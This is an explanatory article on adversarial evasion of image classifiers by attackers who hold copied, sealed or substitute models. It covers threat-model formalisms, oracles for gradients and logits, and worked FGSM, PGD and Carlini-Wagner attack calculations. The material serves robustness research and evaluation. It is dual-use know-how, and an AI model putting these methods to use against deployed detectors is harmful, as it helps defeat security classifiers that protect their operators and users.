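# What an attacker learns from the gradients and logits of a copied classifier

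## What is a copied classifier, and what does its holder get from it?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as cat, dog or frog. Most current classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights on example pictures until the network classifies most of them correctly. The trained classifier is a file of weights and some code to run it, and an outsider can often get the file, a device that runs it, or a good imitation of the classifier.

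An attacker can make a classifier get an input wrong by altering the input carefully. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this evasion. It differs from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with training, and from privacy attacks, in which the attacker extracts information about the training data or the model. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the subject to 2004, when two groups showed that a few changes to the wording of a spam email could get it past a simple filter and leave it readable. According to NIST, two other groups independently found how to use gradients to evade neural networks in 2013, and both methods needed full access to the model. An attacker who holds a copy has some or all of that access. The target is the deployed classifier that the attacker wants to fool, and the copy is whatever model the attacker holds.

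### From picture to label

CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of small pictures in ten classes, contains colour images 32 pixels high and 32 wide. Each pixel consists of three intensities (red, green and blue), so the classifier receives 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. These numbers are the input features, and d is the number of features. Biggio and Roli point out that an attacker always knows the features of an image network, because they are the pixels. With a malware detector, the attacker may have to work out which properties of a program the detector uses.

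The features pass through a series of layers. In a simple network each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of offsets b, and applies a fixed nonlinear function. At the end come c numbers, one for each class. These raw class scores are the logits, z₁ to z_c. They can be negative and they need not add up to anything in particular. A last function, softmax, turns them into probabilities:

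pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_c))

Suppose there are only three classes and the logits for cat, dog and frog are 4, 3 and 0. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 72%, 27% and 1%. The label is the class with the highest score, here "cat". It doesn't show how close the other scores were. Logits of 4, 3.99 and 0 would produce the same label, even though "dog" scored almost as high as "cat".

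Softmax also discards some information, though much less. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so logits of 14, 13 and 10 would give the same 72%, 27% and 1%. Anyone who sees all the probabilities can take their logarithms to recover the logits up to that constant.

Training uses a single number, the loss, to measure how bad an answer is. For classifiers this is usually cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the true class. For the cat picture it is −ln 0.72, about 0.33. If the picture had shown a frog, the loss would have been about 4.33. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, while an attacker looks for changes to the picture that raise it.

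### Input gradients and parameter gradients

A gradient is a list of derivatives, each of which gives how fast a result would change if one quantity changed slightly. A classifier has two gradients that matter here, and researchers often call both of them "the gradient".

The input gradient contains the derivative of the loss, or of a single logit, with respect to each input feature. For the cat picture, it is a list of 3,072 numbers. A large positive entry means that raising that intensity slightly would raise the loss quickly. The parameter gradient contains the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight, which training uses to adjust the weights while the picture stays fixed. Backpropagation computes both gradients by applying the chain rule from the loss backwards through the layers. An attack keeps the weights fixed and uses the input gradient to change the picture.

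The parameter gradient also poses a privacy risk. In federated learning, several parties train one model together by exchanging gradients or updated weights, without sharing their data. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) showed that an attacker can reconstruct the data from a gradient. The attack starts with a random dummy picture and a random dummy class and computes the parameter gradient they would produce. It then adjusts the dummy to reduce the squared distance between this gradient and the one the victim sent, until the two gradients match. On four collections of small images, the result was almost identical to the private original. The conditions favoured the attack, because the network had untrained random weights, and Zhu and colleagues had replaced its nonlinear function and removed its strides (the steps by which a layer skips pixels) to make the mathematics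 work.

Later work has narrowed the threat. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) tests modern image classifiers and object detectors against a server that follows the rules but tries to recover private pictures from the gradients it receives. The paper judges that this kind of matching is unlikely to reconstruct pictures in modern, performance-optimised configurations, even when the gradient comes from a single picture. This conclusion does not cover servers that tamper with the model, or attackers who bring a trained model of what the private pictures look like.

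In federated learning, an attacker can use parameter gradients to recover someone else's private pictures. The holder of a copied classifier chooses which pictures to feed in, so a parameter gradient computed on them could at best return a picture the holder already has. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments* (Queyrut, Schiavoni and Felber, 2023), a paper on hiding part of a model in protected hardware, also distinguishes the parameter gradient, which can reveal private training samples, from the input gradient, which serves only to guide changes to an input.

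### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input altered, within a set limit, so that the classifier gets it wrong. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the common formal definition. For a natural input x and a distance measure D, an altered input x′ is adversarial if the model misclassifies it and D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where ε is the perturbation budget. The attacker may aim for any wrong class or for a particular one, which is harder.

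For images, D is usually a norm of the difference between the two pictures. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single feature, so an ℓ∞ budget of ε lets the attacker change every feature by up to ε. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) used ε = 8 for CIFAR-10, where intensities run from 0 to 255, so each of the 3,072 features may shift by about 3% of its range. The ℓ₂ norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and ℓ₀ is the number of features changed. A budget must be stated with its norm, because a CIFAR-10 picture in which every feature has moved by 8 is at an ℓ∞ distance of 8 and an ℓ₂ distance of about 443.

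The budget ε is meant to be so small that a change within it cannot alter what the picture shows, so any change of label must be an error. It does not match real-world threats well, as Carlini and colleagues concede. Someone who puts stickers on a road sign has no reason to keep the change within ε. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the system had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images and had not used optimisation. The argument for the budget is that it makes robustness measurable, and that a model that fails under small bounded changes will almost certainly fail when larger changes are allowed.

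Robustness is hard to measure because it depends on the worst input within the budget, which random trials rarely find. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure. The input gradient helps an attacker search more efficiently by giving a direction in which to change the input. Researchers report robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. This figure can overstate the model's robustness, since a better attack might cause more errors.

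### Three kinds of copy

Some copies are readable, meaning that their holder can see the weights. The simplest way to get a readable copy is to download one, since developers publish the weights of many models. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), a paper mainly about language models, credits the open release of models and defences with making full access the usual assumption in robustness research. A phone app that classifies pictures offline must also contain a model, and the file may be unprotected in the app's bundle. Queyrut and colleagues outline another method, in which a participant in federated learning copies the shared model from their own machine's memory. The holder of a readable copy can compute anything the developer can, including labels, logits and any gradient. Researchers call this white-box access.

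A sealed copy runs in the attacker's possession, but the attacker cannot read its weights. A common example is a camera or phone that runs its classifier inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of the processor whose contents the device's owner cannot read. The owner can still give the classifier pictures and collect its output, which may be a label, a list of scores or both. A copy can also be partly sealed. Queyrut and colleagues protect only the layers nearest the input, so that an attacker who sees the rest of the network cannot use the chain rule to compute gradients all the way back to the pixels.

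To make a substitute copy, the attacker sends pictures to the target through its public interface (its API), records the answers, and trains a new model to imitate them. Biggio and Roli call the result a surrogate classifier. The attacker can see all of the substitute's weights and gradients, but these gradients help against the target only if an adversarial example that works on the substitute also works on the target, a property called transfer. If the attacker instead has a readable copy that matches the target exactly, any adversarial example that works on the copy also works on the target.

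### What changes offline

Most of the protection for a deployed classifier is on the server. The operator can limit how many pictures a user may submit in an hour, charge for each one, and check the logs for anyone submitting thousands of near-identical pictures. NIST's *Guide to General Server Security* recommends keeping logs to preserve evidence of an attack and help secure the system afterwards.

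According to NIST, the main difficulty for an attacker who can only query a model is keeping the number of queries down, and recent methods often succeed with fewer than 1,000. An attacker running a copy on their own machine can make unlimited queries, and nobody charges for them or logs them. The queries still take computing time, but not much. If one run takes a thousandth of a second, a million runs take under 17 minutes. The attacker can also fail as often as they like, and approach the target only once they have a picture that works on the copy.

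To train a substitute copy, the attacker has to query the target through its interface, where the operator can count, record and charge for the queries. Only the later search for adversarial examples takes place offline.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and the missing key

Cipher designers have long had to assume that the enemy will get hold of their equipment. In 1883, when the telegraph had made field ciphers common and battlefield capture likely, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a cipher system should be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is known. NIST gives server administrators the same advice, which it calls open design. The opposite is security by obscurity, which depends on the attacker not knowing how the system works.

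The principle allows some secrets, such as a cipher key, which is short, random and quick to change. Carlini and colleagues turn this into two conditions for any secret used in a defence against adversarial examples. The defender must be able to replace the secret efficiently if it leaks, and an attacker who queries the system must not be able to extract any information about it. A fixed random vector added to every output of the network fails the second condition, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

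A classifier has no obvious equivalent of a cipher's key. Carlini and colleagues do not apply these tests to a classifier's weights, but the weights seem to do badly on both. Replacing them means retraining the model, and the old attack may still work afterwards because, as NIST notes in its account of transfer, separately trained models tend to learn overlapping decision boundaries. Extraction is also a problem because a good cipher's output reveals nothing useful about the key, whereas a classifier's output is meant to be informative and always depends on the weights. Model extraction, the recovery of a model's parameters or behaviour from its outputs, relies on that dependence.

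Some researchers have tried to add a secret key to a classifier. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) invokes Kerckhoffs and puts a secret block into an otherwise public classifier. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) uses a key to transform each picture before it enters the model. Kerckhoffs wanted keys to be easy to change, but changing this one requires retraining the model. The defense also assumes that the attacker never sees the model's output under the correct key, but anyone holding a sealed copy with the key inside would see that output for every picture they tried.

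Obscurity also has a more technical sense in this field. Uesato and colleagues apply it to a model that has adversarial examples within the budget that a particular attack fails to find. They define the model's obscurity to that attack as the highest loss possible within the budget minus the loss the attack reaches, averaged over inputs. This gap can appear by accident, even on a model whose weights are public, when the attack is weak.

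A defender who cannot stop others from getting a copy may still restrict what it returns, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists the type of output among the things a defender might control. The outputs differ greatly in size. The table shows how many numbers one run yields for a model with d input features and c classes, first for CIFAR-10 pictures and then for a common larger format, 224 × 224 pixels with 1,000 classes. Computing the gradient of every logit separately gives an attacker c × d numbers, or 30,720 for CIFAR-10.

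| Output | What it contains | Size | 32 × 32 pixels, 10 classes | 224 × 224 pixels, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | The class with the highest score | One class index | 1 | 1 |
| Logits | A raw score for each class | c numbers | 10 | 1,000 |
| Input gradient | A derivative for each input feature | d numbers for each scalar differentiated (the loss, or one logit) | 3,072 | 150,528 |

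## How is the attacker's access written down formally?

An attacker who wants to fool a classifier has to find the altered picture that does the most damage while staying within certain limits. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, write this as an optimisation problem:

x* ∈ arg max A(x′, y, κ), over all x′ in Φ(x)

The original picture is x, its true class is y, and x′ is an altered version. Φ(x) is the set of altered versions the attacker can use. The objective A measures how effective x′ is as an attack, and κ (kappa) stands for what the attacker knows about the target. The solution x* is a picture in Φ(x) with the highest value of A.

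For evasion, two constraints define Φ(x). The first is the perturbation budget, ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε, where p names the norm. The second is a lower and an upper bound on every feature, which keeps pixel intensities between 0 and 255. These bounds can also describe an attacker who controls only part of an image, since setting both bounds of a pixel to its original value freezes it. If the attacker knows the target's weights w, the objective is the loss, ℓ(y, x′, w). An attacker who doesn't know them can train a substitute and solve the same problem with its weights ŵ.

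Demontis and colleagues work with two classes. For more than two, Biggio and Roli take the highest score among the wrong classes and subtract the score of the true class. For the cat picture, with logits of 4 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for frog, this difference starts at 3 − 4 = −1, and the label changes once the attacker pushes it above zero. An attacker who specifically wants the label "frog" maximises the frog score minus the highest other score, a difference that starts at 0 − 4 = −4.

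In this formulation the search continues past zero. Biggio and Roli argue that an attacker with a fixed budget has good reason to use all of it and make the error as confident as possible. They therefore object to the common idea that an adversarial example should be the smallest change that flips the label, though that change is useful for measuring how sensitive a model is. For a security test, they recommend repeating the attack with increasing budgets and plotting how accuracy falls.

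### Knowledge as a list of four things

Biggio and Roli break the attacker's knowledge into four components, which Demontis and colleagues write as κ = (D, X, f, w). D is the training data, X is the feature set, f is the learning algorithm and the objective it minimises, and w is the trained parameters. A hat over a symbol means the attacker has only an approximation of that component.

With perfect knowledge, the attacker has all four, (D, X, f, w). Biggio and Roli call this white-box and use it to find the worst damage an attack could do. With limited knowledge, which they call grey-box, the attacker typically knows the features and the kind of algorithm, collects data from a similar source, and trains a surrogate on it. This gives (D̂, X, f, ŵ), or (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ) if the kind of algorithm is unknown too. Zero knowledge, or black-box, is (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ). Biggio and Roli admit that "zero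 knowledge" is an exaggeration. Anyone attacking a classifier of animals knows that its developers trained it on pictures of animals, and can use that to guess a good deal about the data.

The holder of a readable copy has the features, the architecture and the weights, but usually not the training data, so the tuple is (D̂, X, f, w), which doesn't match any of these cases. The missing data should matter little for evasion, because D does not appear in the loss ℓ(y, x′, w) that the attacker maximises.

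The tuple also has no entry for queries, which is a more serious gap when the copy is sealed. Someone who can run a sealed copy a million times may have the same tuple as someone who has never received an answer from the target. This gap has already caused confusion over names. The "black-box" attacker of Demontis and colleagues knows the features, trains a surrogate on similar data and cannot query the target, which gives (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ). Biggio and Roli, who also co-wrote the Demontis paper, had called the same tuple grey-box.

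*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* avoids these names and lists what a defender might reveal or keep secret: the architecture and weights, the training algorithm and training data, and any randomness the model uses when it classifies (either the values it draws or only their distribution). If the weights are secret, the defender must also state whether the attacker may query the model and whether queries return logits or only a label. According to the paper, a convincing threat model should grant the attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and query access.

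### Information extraction oracles

A list of secrets does not show which of two attackers is better informed. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, a survey whose title abbreviates "systematisation of knowledge", address this with what they call information extraction oracles. Such an oracle takes a query and returns one specified kind of information. It can also have a state, such as the number of queries left, k. They define five oracles for information about a target model M:

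| Oracle | Answer to a query with picture x | Query limit |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, O_M | All the weights | None |
| Architecture, O_A | The exact architecture | None |
| Possible architectures, O_SPA | A set of architectures that includes the right one | None |
| Scores, O_S | The logits or probabilities for x | k |
| Labels, O_L | The label for x | k |

Further oracles cover the data, the training procedure and the defence. The data may be the original training set, other samples from the same distribution, or unrelated data. The attacker may know the whole training procedure or only a fact about it, such as which loss it uses. One defence oracle returns the method and its exact parameters, and another returns the method and a set of candidate parameters. An attacker who has only the method and the candidates fits Kerckhoffs's assumption that the attacker knows the system but not the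 key.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum then order the oracles by dominance. O₁ dominates O₂, written O₂ ⊏ O₁, if an efficient procedure can turn O₁'s answer into O₂'s answer for every input. This definition leaves out some extra rules for answers that are sets or lists. The score oracle dominates the label oracle because an attacker can find the label by picking the highest score, but can't recover the scores from the label alone. When neither of two oracles dominates the other, an attacker who has both holds a combined oracle, O_A&B(x) = [O_A(x), O_B(x)].

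The parameter oracle dominates scores and architecture combined, because an attacker with the weights can rebuild the model, read off its architecture and run it on any picture to get its scores. The reverse doesn't hold in general. Fenaux and Kerschbaum point out that an attacker with enough queries can find a linear model's weights by solving a system of linear equations, but that infinitely many sets of weights may fit any finite number of answers from a nonlinear model. The attacker therefore can't always determine the exact weights, as domination requires. Fenaux and Kerschbaum note that model-stealing attacks do approximate the weights, and an approximation is often enough for an attacker.

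### Adding a gradient oracle

None of these oracles returns only input gradients, but a system could. For instance, a sealed classifier might explain its decisions by showing how strongly each pixel affected the score. Let O_G be an oracle that takes a picture and a choice of one number, either a logit or the loss for a stated class, and returns the derivative of that number with respect to each feature.

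The parameter oracle dominates O_G, because anyone with the weights can run backpropagation. O_G does not dominate the parameter oracle, even with unlimited queries, because adding the same constant to every offset in the last layer changes the parameters and shifts all the logits equally but leaves every input gradient unchanged.

Scores and gradients are harder to rank, because neither determines the other at a given input. Consider a classifier with one input feature x and two classes, whose second logit is always 0. If the first logit is x in one model and 5x in another, both models return logits of 0 and 0 at x = 0, but the derivatives of the first logit are 1 and 5. If the first logit is instead x in one model and x + 3 in the other, its derivative is 1 in both, but at x = −1 the logit is −1 in one and 2 in the other, so the models return different labels. A single gradient of the loss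 does not determine the logits either, since a steep model with high confidence can produce the same gradient as a shallow model with low confidence.

At a single query, then, O_S and O_G are incomparable. Their combination O_S&G dominates each of them, and O_M dominates the combination.

An attacker who holds a copy can query it as often as they want, which narrows the difference between having gradients and having only scores. With scores alone, they can nudge each feature up and down and estimate the gradient from the change in the score. This takes two runs per feature, or 6,144 runs for a CIFAR-10 picture, which is about six seconds at a millisecond per run. A 224 × 224 picture needs 301,056 runs, or about five minutes.

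It is also possible to go from gradients to scores. Suppose the attacker asks for the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at one picture, once for each class, and calls the answers g₁ to g_c. With logits zᵢ and probabilities pᵢ, the chain rule gives

g_y = (p₁∇z₁ + … + p_c∇z_c) − ∇z_y

Multiplying each g_y by p_y and adding up the results gives

p₁g₁ + p₂g₂ + … + p_c g_c = 0

The attacker knows the gradients and can solve this equation for the probabilities, which must also add up to 1. The solution is unique unless the gradients satisfy another linear relation. With two classes, if the gradient for the first class is a quarter as long as the gradient for the second, the first class has a probability of 80% and the second 20%. For a CIFAR-10 picture, ten gradient queries would normally reveal all ten probabilities, and with them the logits up to a constant. Hiding the scores therefore protects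 very little if the defender still returns loss gradients for any class the attacker names.

*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa, 2024) draws a similar, practical distinction between three levels of access. A black-box attacker sees the model's probabilities ("soft labels" in the paper) and can compute the loss from them. A gradient attacker also sees the input gradient of the loss. An attacker with full training-time access also knows the architecture and the weights. These levels correspond roughly to the oracles O_S, O_S&G and O_M. Each level includes the one below it, so no attacker has gradients without probabilities. The paper also has no attacker who sees only labels.

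Full access to the weights gives the attacker the same gradients as O_S&G, but O_S&G can be queried only on the complete model. With the weights, the attacker can also run half of the model or replace a component that makes the gradients useless. Boytsov and colleagues built models that withstand standard gradient attacks but fail against an attacker who uses the weights in these ways.

Even full access, as they define it, excludes the random values that a model draws when it classifies an input. Some of their models choose one of three networks at random for every query, so an attacker with all three sets of weights still does not know which network the model will use next.

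### The adversarial example game

Cryptographers often define security as a game, with rules for what each player knows, who moves when and what counts as a win. Fenaux and Kerschbaum do the same for adversarial examples. The defender trains a model M and has a distinguisher D, a test that returns 1 for pictures it classifies as adversarial and 0 for the rest. In most experiments the distinguisher only checks that the change to the picture stays within ε, as a substitute for a person looking at it.

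The attacker uses their oracles to generate candidate pictures, checks them against D′, which represents what they know about the distinguisher, and submits one that passes. The defender applies D to the picture and then classifies it, running any preprocessing or defence used at that stage. The attacker wins if D returns 0 and the label is wrong or, in a targeted attack, is the chosen class.

The average result over many games is the expected success rate. It overstates the strength of attacks on inaccurate classifiers, which misclassify many unaltered pictures anyway. Fenaux and Kerschbaum therefore propose a relative score, the square of the success rate minus the square of the error rate on unaltered pictures. An attack that succeeds 97.3% of the time against a model with a 13.1% error rate scores 0.973² − 0.131² = 0.930.

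They used these measures to ask which knowledge matters most. They gathered 83 papers, kept 20 for quality and relevance, and compared untargeted attacks with small perturbations on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Against undefended ImageNet models, an attack that used only labels succeeded 99.5% of the time, and one that used only scores succeeded 98.5% of the time. Attacks that used only the parameters succeeded between 97% and 100% of the time. Once an attacker could query the model at all, richer access made almost no difference to the success rate. It may still have made a large difference to the number of queries needed, which the comparison leaves out. The attacks also used different norms, so small differences between these figures mean little.

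Attackers without access to the target depended much more on what else they knew. Three attacks on ImageNet that prepared their own models with the original training data and training procedure reached average success rates of 72%, 80% and 93%. On CIFAR-10, an attack with the training data reached 93%, while one with only unrelated data reached 47%. Fenaux and Kerschbaum conclude that training data is critical in this setting. But the 47% comes from a single custom model, and they treat it as unreliable. They also criticise the papers on transfer for using the defender's training procedure without listing it as an assumption.

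Another of the paper's conclusions, that transfer attacks can do about as well as white-box attacks against defended models, looks weaker. On CIFAR-10 the transfer attack has a relative score of 0.167, against 0.163 and 0.160 for two white-box attacks, but these scores come from attacks on different models. Four of the five models in the transfer test used the same defence, ensemble adversarial training. On the fifth, which used a different form of adversarial training, the attack succeeded only 21.6% of the time, and that model already misclassified 12.9% of unaltered pictures. The paper also wrongly gives the average success rate as 47.5%, when the five individual rates average 42.5%.

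None of the 83 papers used information about a defence, so the survey provides no evidence on how much an attacker gains from knowing that a defence exists or how it works.

### The game with a copy

Fenaux and Kerschbaum's game already ends with a single submission. To describe an attacker with a copy, it is enough to let the oracles answer questions about the copy, C, and to remove the query limit:

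1. Setup: the defender trains the target M and deploys it with a distinguisher D. The attacker obtains C and one or more oracles for it.
2. Offline phase: the attacker takes a picture x of class y, queries the oracles for C without limit (k = ∞), and checks candidates with D′. The defender sees none of this.
3. Submission: the attacker sends one picture x′ to the target, and wins if D(x′) = 0 and M's label for x′ is not y. In a targeted attack, the label must be the chosen class.

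With a readable copy, C is the same model as M, and the attacker has the parameter oracle O_M. With a sealed copy, C is still the same model as M, but the attacker has only O_L or O_S, and perhaps O_G. With a substitute, the attacker has every parameter of C, but C is a different model from M, so the game must include an earlier phase in which the attacker queries the target, with a finite k.

If C and M are identical, including any preprocessing, and neither uses randomness, the attacker needs only the label oracle to find out M's label for x′ before sending it. In principle, the label oracle is also enough for the search, because the attacker could try every allowed picture. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8, however, each of the 3,072 features of a CIFAR-10 picture can take up to 17 whole-number values, which makes up to 17³⁰⁷² pictures, or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, too many to try even offline. Hiding the logits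 and gradients of an exact sealed copy can therefore make an adversarial example harder to find, but the attacker can still recognise one.

The attacker is less certain of the result if the target draws random values. They can run the copy many times on the same x′ to estimate how often the attack works, but it may still fail on the single submission to the target.

### What "white-box" and "black-box" leave unclear

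*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current NIST taxonomy, separates what attackers can do from what they know. It lists six capabilities: control over training data, the model, test inputs and source code; limits on the attacker's control of training labels; and query access. Query access means sending inputs to a model and receiving predictions as labels or confidence scores. The definition does not mention gradients, so a sealed copy that returned them would not clearly fit the taxonomy.

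Vassilev and colleagues classify an attacker's knowledge with the usual three terms, white-box, grey-box and black-box, but they describe white-box access in two ways. In their general account, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data. Someone who knows the model and its parameters but not the training data is an example of a grey-box attacker. Their description of white-box evasion, however, mentions only the architecture and parameters. Someone who downloads a published classifier without its training data is therefore a grey-box attacker under the general account but white-box under the description of evasion.

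The table shows how three of the frameworks would classify four attackers.

| Attacker | Biggio and Roli | Demontis and colleagues | Vassilev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the weights but not the training data | Grey-box, though not a named case | Neither white-box nor black-box | White-box or grey-box |
| Knows the features, trains a substitute on similar data and cannot query the target | Grey-box | Black-box | Grey-box or black-box |
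| Queries a remote target for labels or scores and knows little else | Black-box | Not covered | Black-box |
| Runs a sealed copy without limit and knows little else | Black-box | Not covered | Black-box |

The frameworks also differ on which attacker is most realistic. Demontis and colleagues think it is one who cannot query the target. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical because they use interfaces already open to ordinary users.

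An attack labelled "black-box" can also require a great deal of knowledge about the target. Fenaux and Kerschbaum apply their scheme to a well-known paper on adversarial training by Madry and colleagues. That paper uses the label for an attack prepared on an independently trained copy of the same network. To train that copy, the attacker needs the target's architecture, training data and training procedure.

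The term "black-box" doesn't specify the number of queries, which is its most important omission for copied classifiers. It covers both a person who sends 900 pictures to a paid service and someone who runs a camera's sealed classifier a billion times at home.

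## How are gradients, logits and labels each used to craft an adversarial example?

A very small classifier makes the different attacks easy to compare, because a reader can check every step by hand. It has three input features, each between 0 and 1, and computes a single score:

f(x) = w·x + b, with w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −0.5

The score is the cat logit minus the dog logit, with the dog logit fixed at 0. A positive score means "cat" and a negative one means "dog". The input x = (0.6, 0.3, 0.4) scores 1.2 − 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.6, so its label is "cat". The attacker wants the label "dog" and may change each feature by at most ε.

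### The fast gradient sign method

Suppose the attacker has the input gradient g of the loss L at x. For a small change η, a first-order expansion gives

L(x + η) ≈ L(x) + η₁g₁ + η₂g₂ + … + η_d g_d

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker can choose each ηᵢ freely between −ε and ε. Each term is largest when ηᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. The best change is therefore

η = ε · sign(g)

and it raises the approximate loss by ε times the sum of the absolute values of g. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced this as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs only one gradient, and only the signs of its entries.

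In the example, the model gives "cat" a probability of 1/(1 + e^−0.6), or 64.6%, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is about (−0.71, 0.35, −0.18). The attacker therefore lowers the first and third features by ε and raises the second by ε. The score falls by 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5 for each unit of ε, so the label flips once ε exceeds 0.6/3.5, about 0.171. With ε = 0.18, the new input is (0.42, 0.48, 0.22) and its score is −0.03. Since this model is linear, the expansion of its score is exact, and no change with an ℓ∞ norm below 0.6/3.5 could flip the label.

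The best step depends on the norm. For an ℓ₂ budget, the attacker moves in proportion to the gradient instead of using only its signs. In the example, the nearest input classified as "dog" is just over 0.262 away in ℓ₂ distance, but reaching it means changing the first feature by 0.229, which exceeds an ℓ∞ budget of 0.18.

Goodfellow and colleagues also used this calculation to explain why changes too small to notice can have a large effect. In a linear model of CIFAR-10 pictures whose 3,072 weights all have size 0.01, a sign step with ε = 8/255 shifts the score by 0.96. Random noise of the same size typically shifts it by about 0.017, because most of the small effects cancel.

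Goodfellow and colleagues ran their experiments on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. On MNIST, with intensities from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25, a simple linear classifier got 99.9% of the altered pictures wrong. A neural network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On CIFAR-10 the error rate was 87.15% at ε = 0.1, but the pictures had been rescaled first, so this ε isn't directly comparable with one stated in raw intensities.

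*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this. Many networks are exactly linear within small regions of the input space, so if the explanation held strictly, a picture and its FGSM version would lie in the same region. The 2019 paper found them in different regions, and found more nonlinearity in the FGSM direction than in a random one.

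That rules out exact linearity, but the slope may change very little from one region to the next. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, measured the logit of the attacker's chosen class along the straight line from a picture to its adversarial version. For the first 1,000 test pictures of both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9, which is close enough to linear for a gradient attack.

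### Projected gradient descent

If the slope does change along the way, one long step can go wrong. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and computes a new gradient after each:

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t)) )

α is the step size, and Π moves the result back to the nearest allowed picture. Under an ℓ∞ budget, Π clips each feature to stay within ε of its original value and within the valid range. In the example, with ε = 0.18 and α = 0.05, the score goes from 0.6 to 0.425, 0.25, 0.075 and then −0.03. The fourth step would have brought each feature's total change to 0.20, but Π cuts this back to 0.18. PGD ends at the same point as FGSM here because the gradient of a linear model never changes direction.

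On a neural network, different starting points can lead to different adversarial examples. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures. The end points lay far apart, but their losses were very similar. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients of the loss would do much better than PGD, but conceded that their restarts might have missed isolated points with a much higher loss.

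The extra steps matter most against a network that resists simple attacks. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on new adversarial examples generated throughout training, a method called adversarial training, and then attacked it with ε = 8. Its accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered pictures, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. An evaluator who stopped at FGSM would have overstated robust accuracy by more than ten percentage points. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, the corresponding network's accuracy fell from 95.6% under FGSM to 89.3% under 100 steps of PGD with 20 restarts, which takes 2,000 gradients per picture.

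*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack

FGSM and PGD fix the budget and maximise the loss. Carlini and Wagner instead look for the smallest change that gives a picture a chosen label t. In its ℓ₂ form, their attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · m(x + δ)

m(x′) = max( (highest logit among the other classes) − z_t(x′), −κ )

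The first term keeps the change δ small. The second term is positive as long as some other class has a higher logit than t. With κ = 0, it stops falling once t matches the highest other logit, so the attacker has no reason to raise t's logit further. With a larger κ, the attacker must produce a more confident error, which gives a margin of safety when the copy differs from the target.

The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. In the example, m equals the score f until f reaches zero, and the solution moves x by −(c/2)w. With c = 0.1, this lowers the score only to 0.34, and the label stays "cat". The attack first reaches the boundary at c = 0.229, with a change of ℓ₂ length 0.262, the shortest possible. Raising c further does not change the ideal solution, but on real networks it can make gradient descent move too quickly towards the target class and end with a larger change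 than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore search for the smallest c that works.

Carlini and Wagner also had to keep every pixel intensity in the valid range. Clipping after each step can disrupt optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next, so they wrote each intensity as ½(tanh(vᵢ) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimised v. A real picture has whole-number intensities, so the attacker must then round the result. If the changes are very small, rounding can undo the attack, in which case Carlini and Wagner adjust one pixel value at a time until the attack works again.

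The ℓ₀ attack, which tries to change as few pixels as possible, runs the ℓ₂ attack repeatedly. After each run, it uses the gradient to find the pixel whose change contributed least, restores that pixel's original value and leaves it unchanged in later runs. On Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that takes 89,401-pixel images, changing 48 pixels on average was enough to cause any error, and 410 to produce a randomly chosen label.

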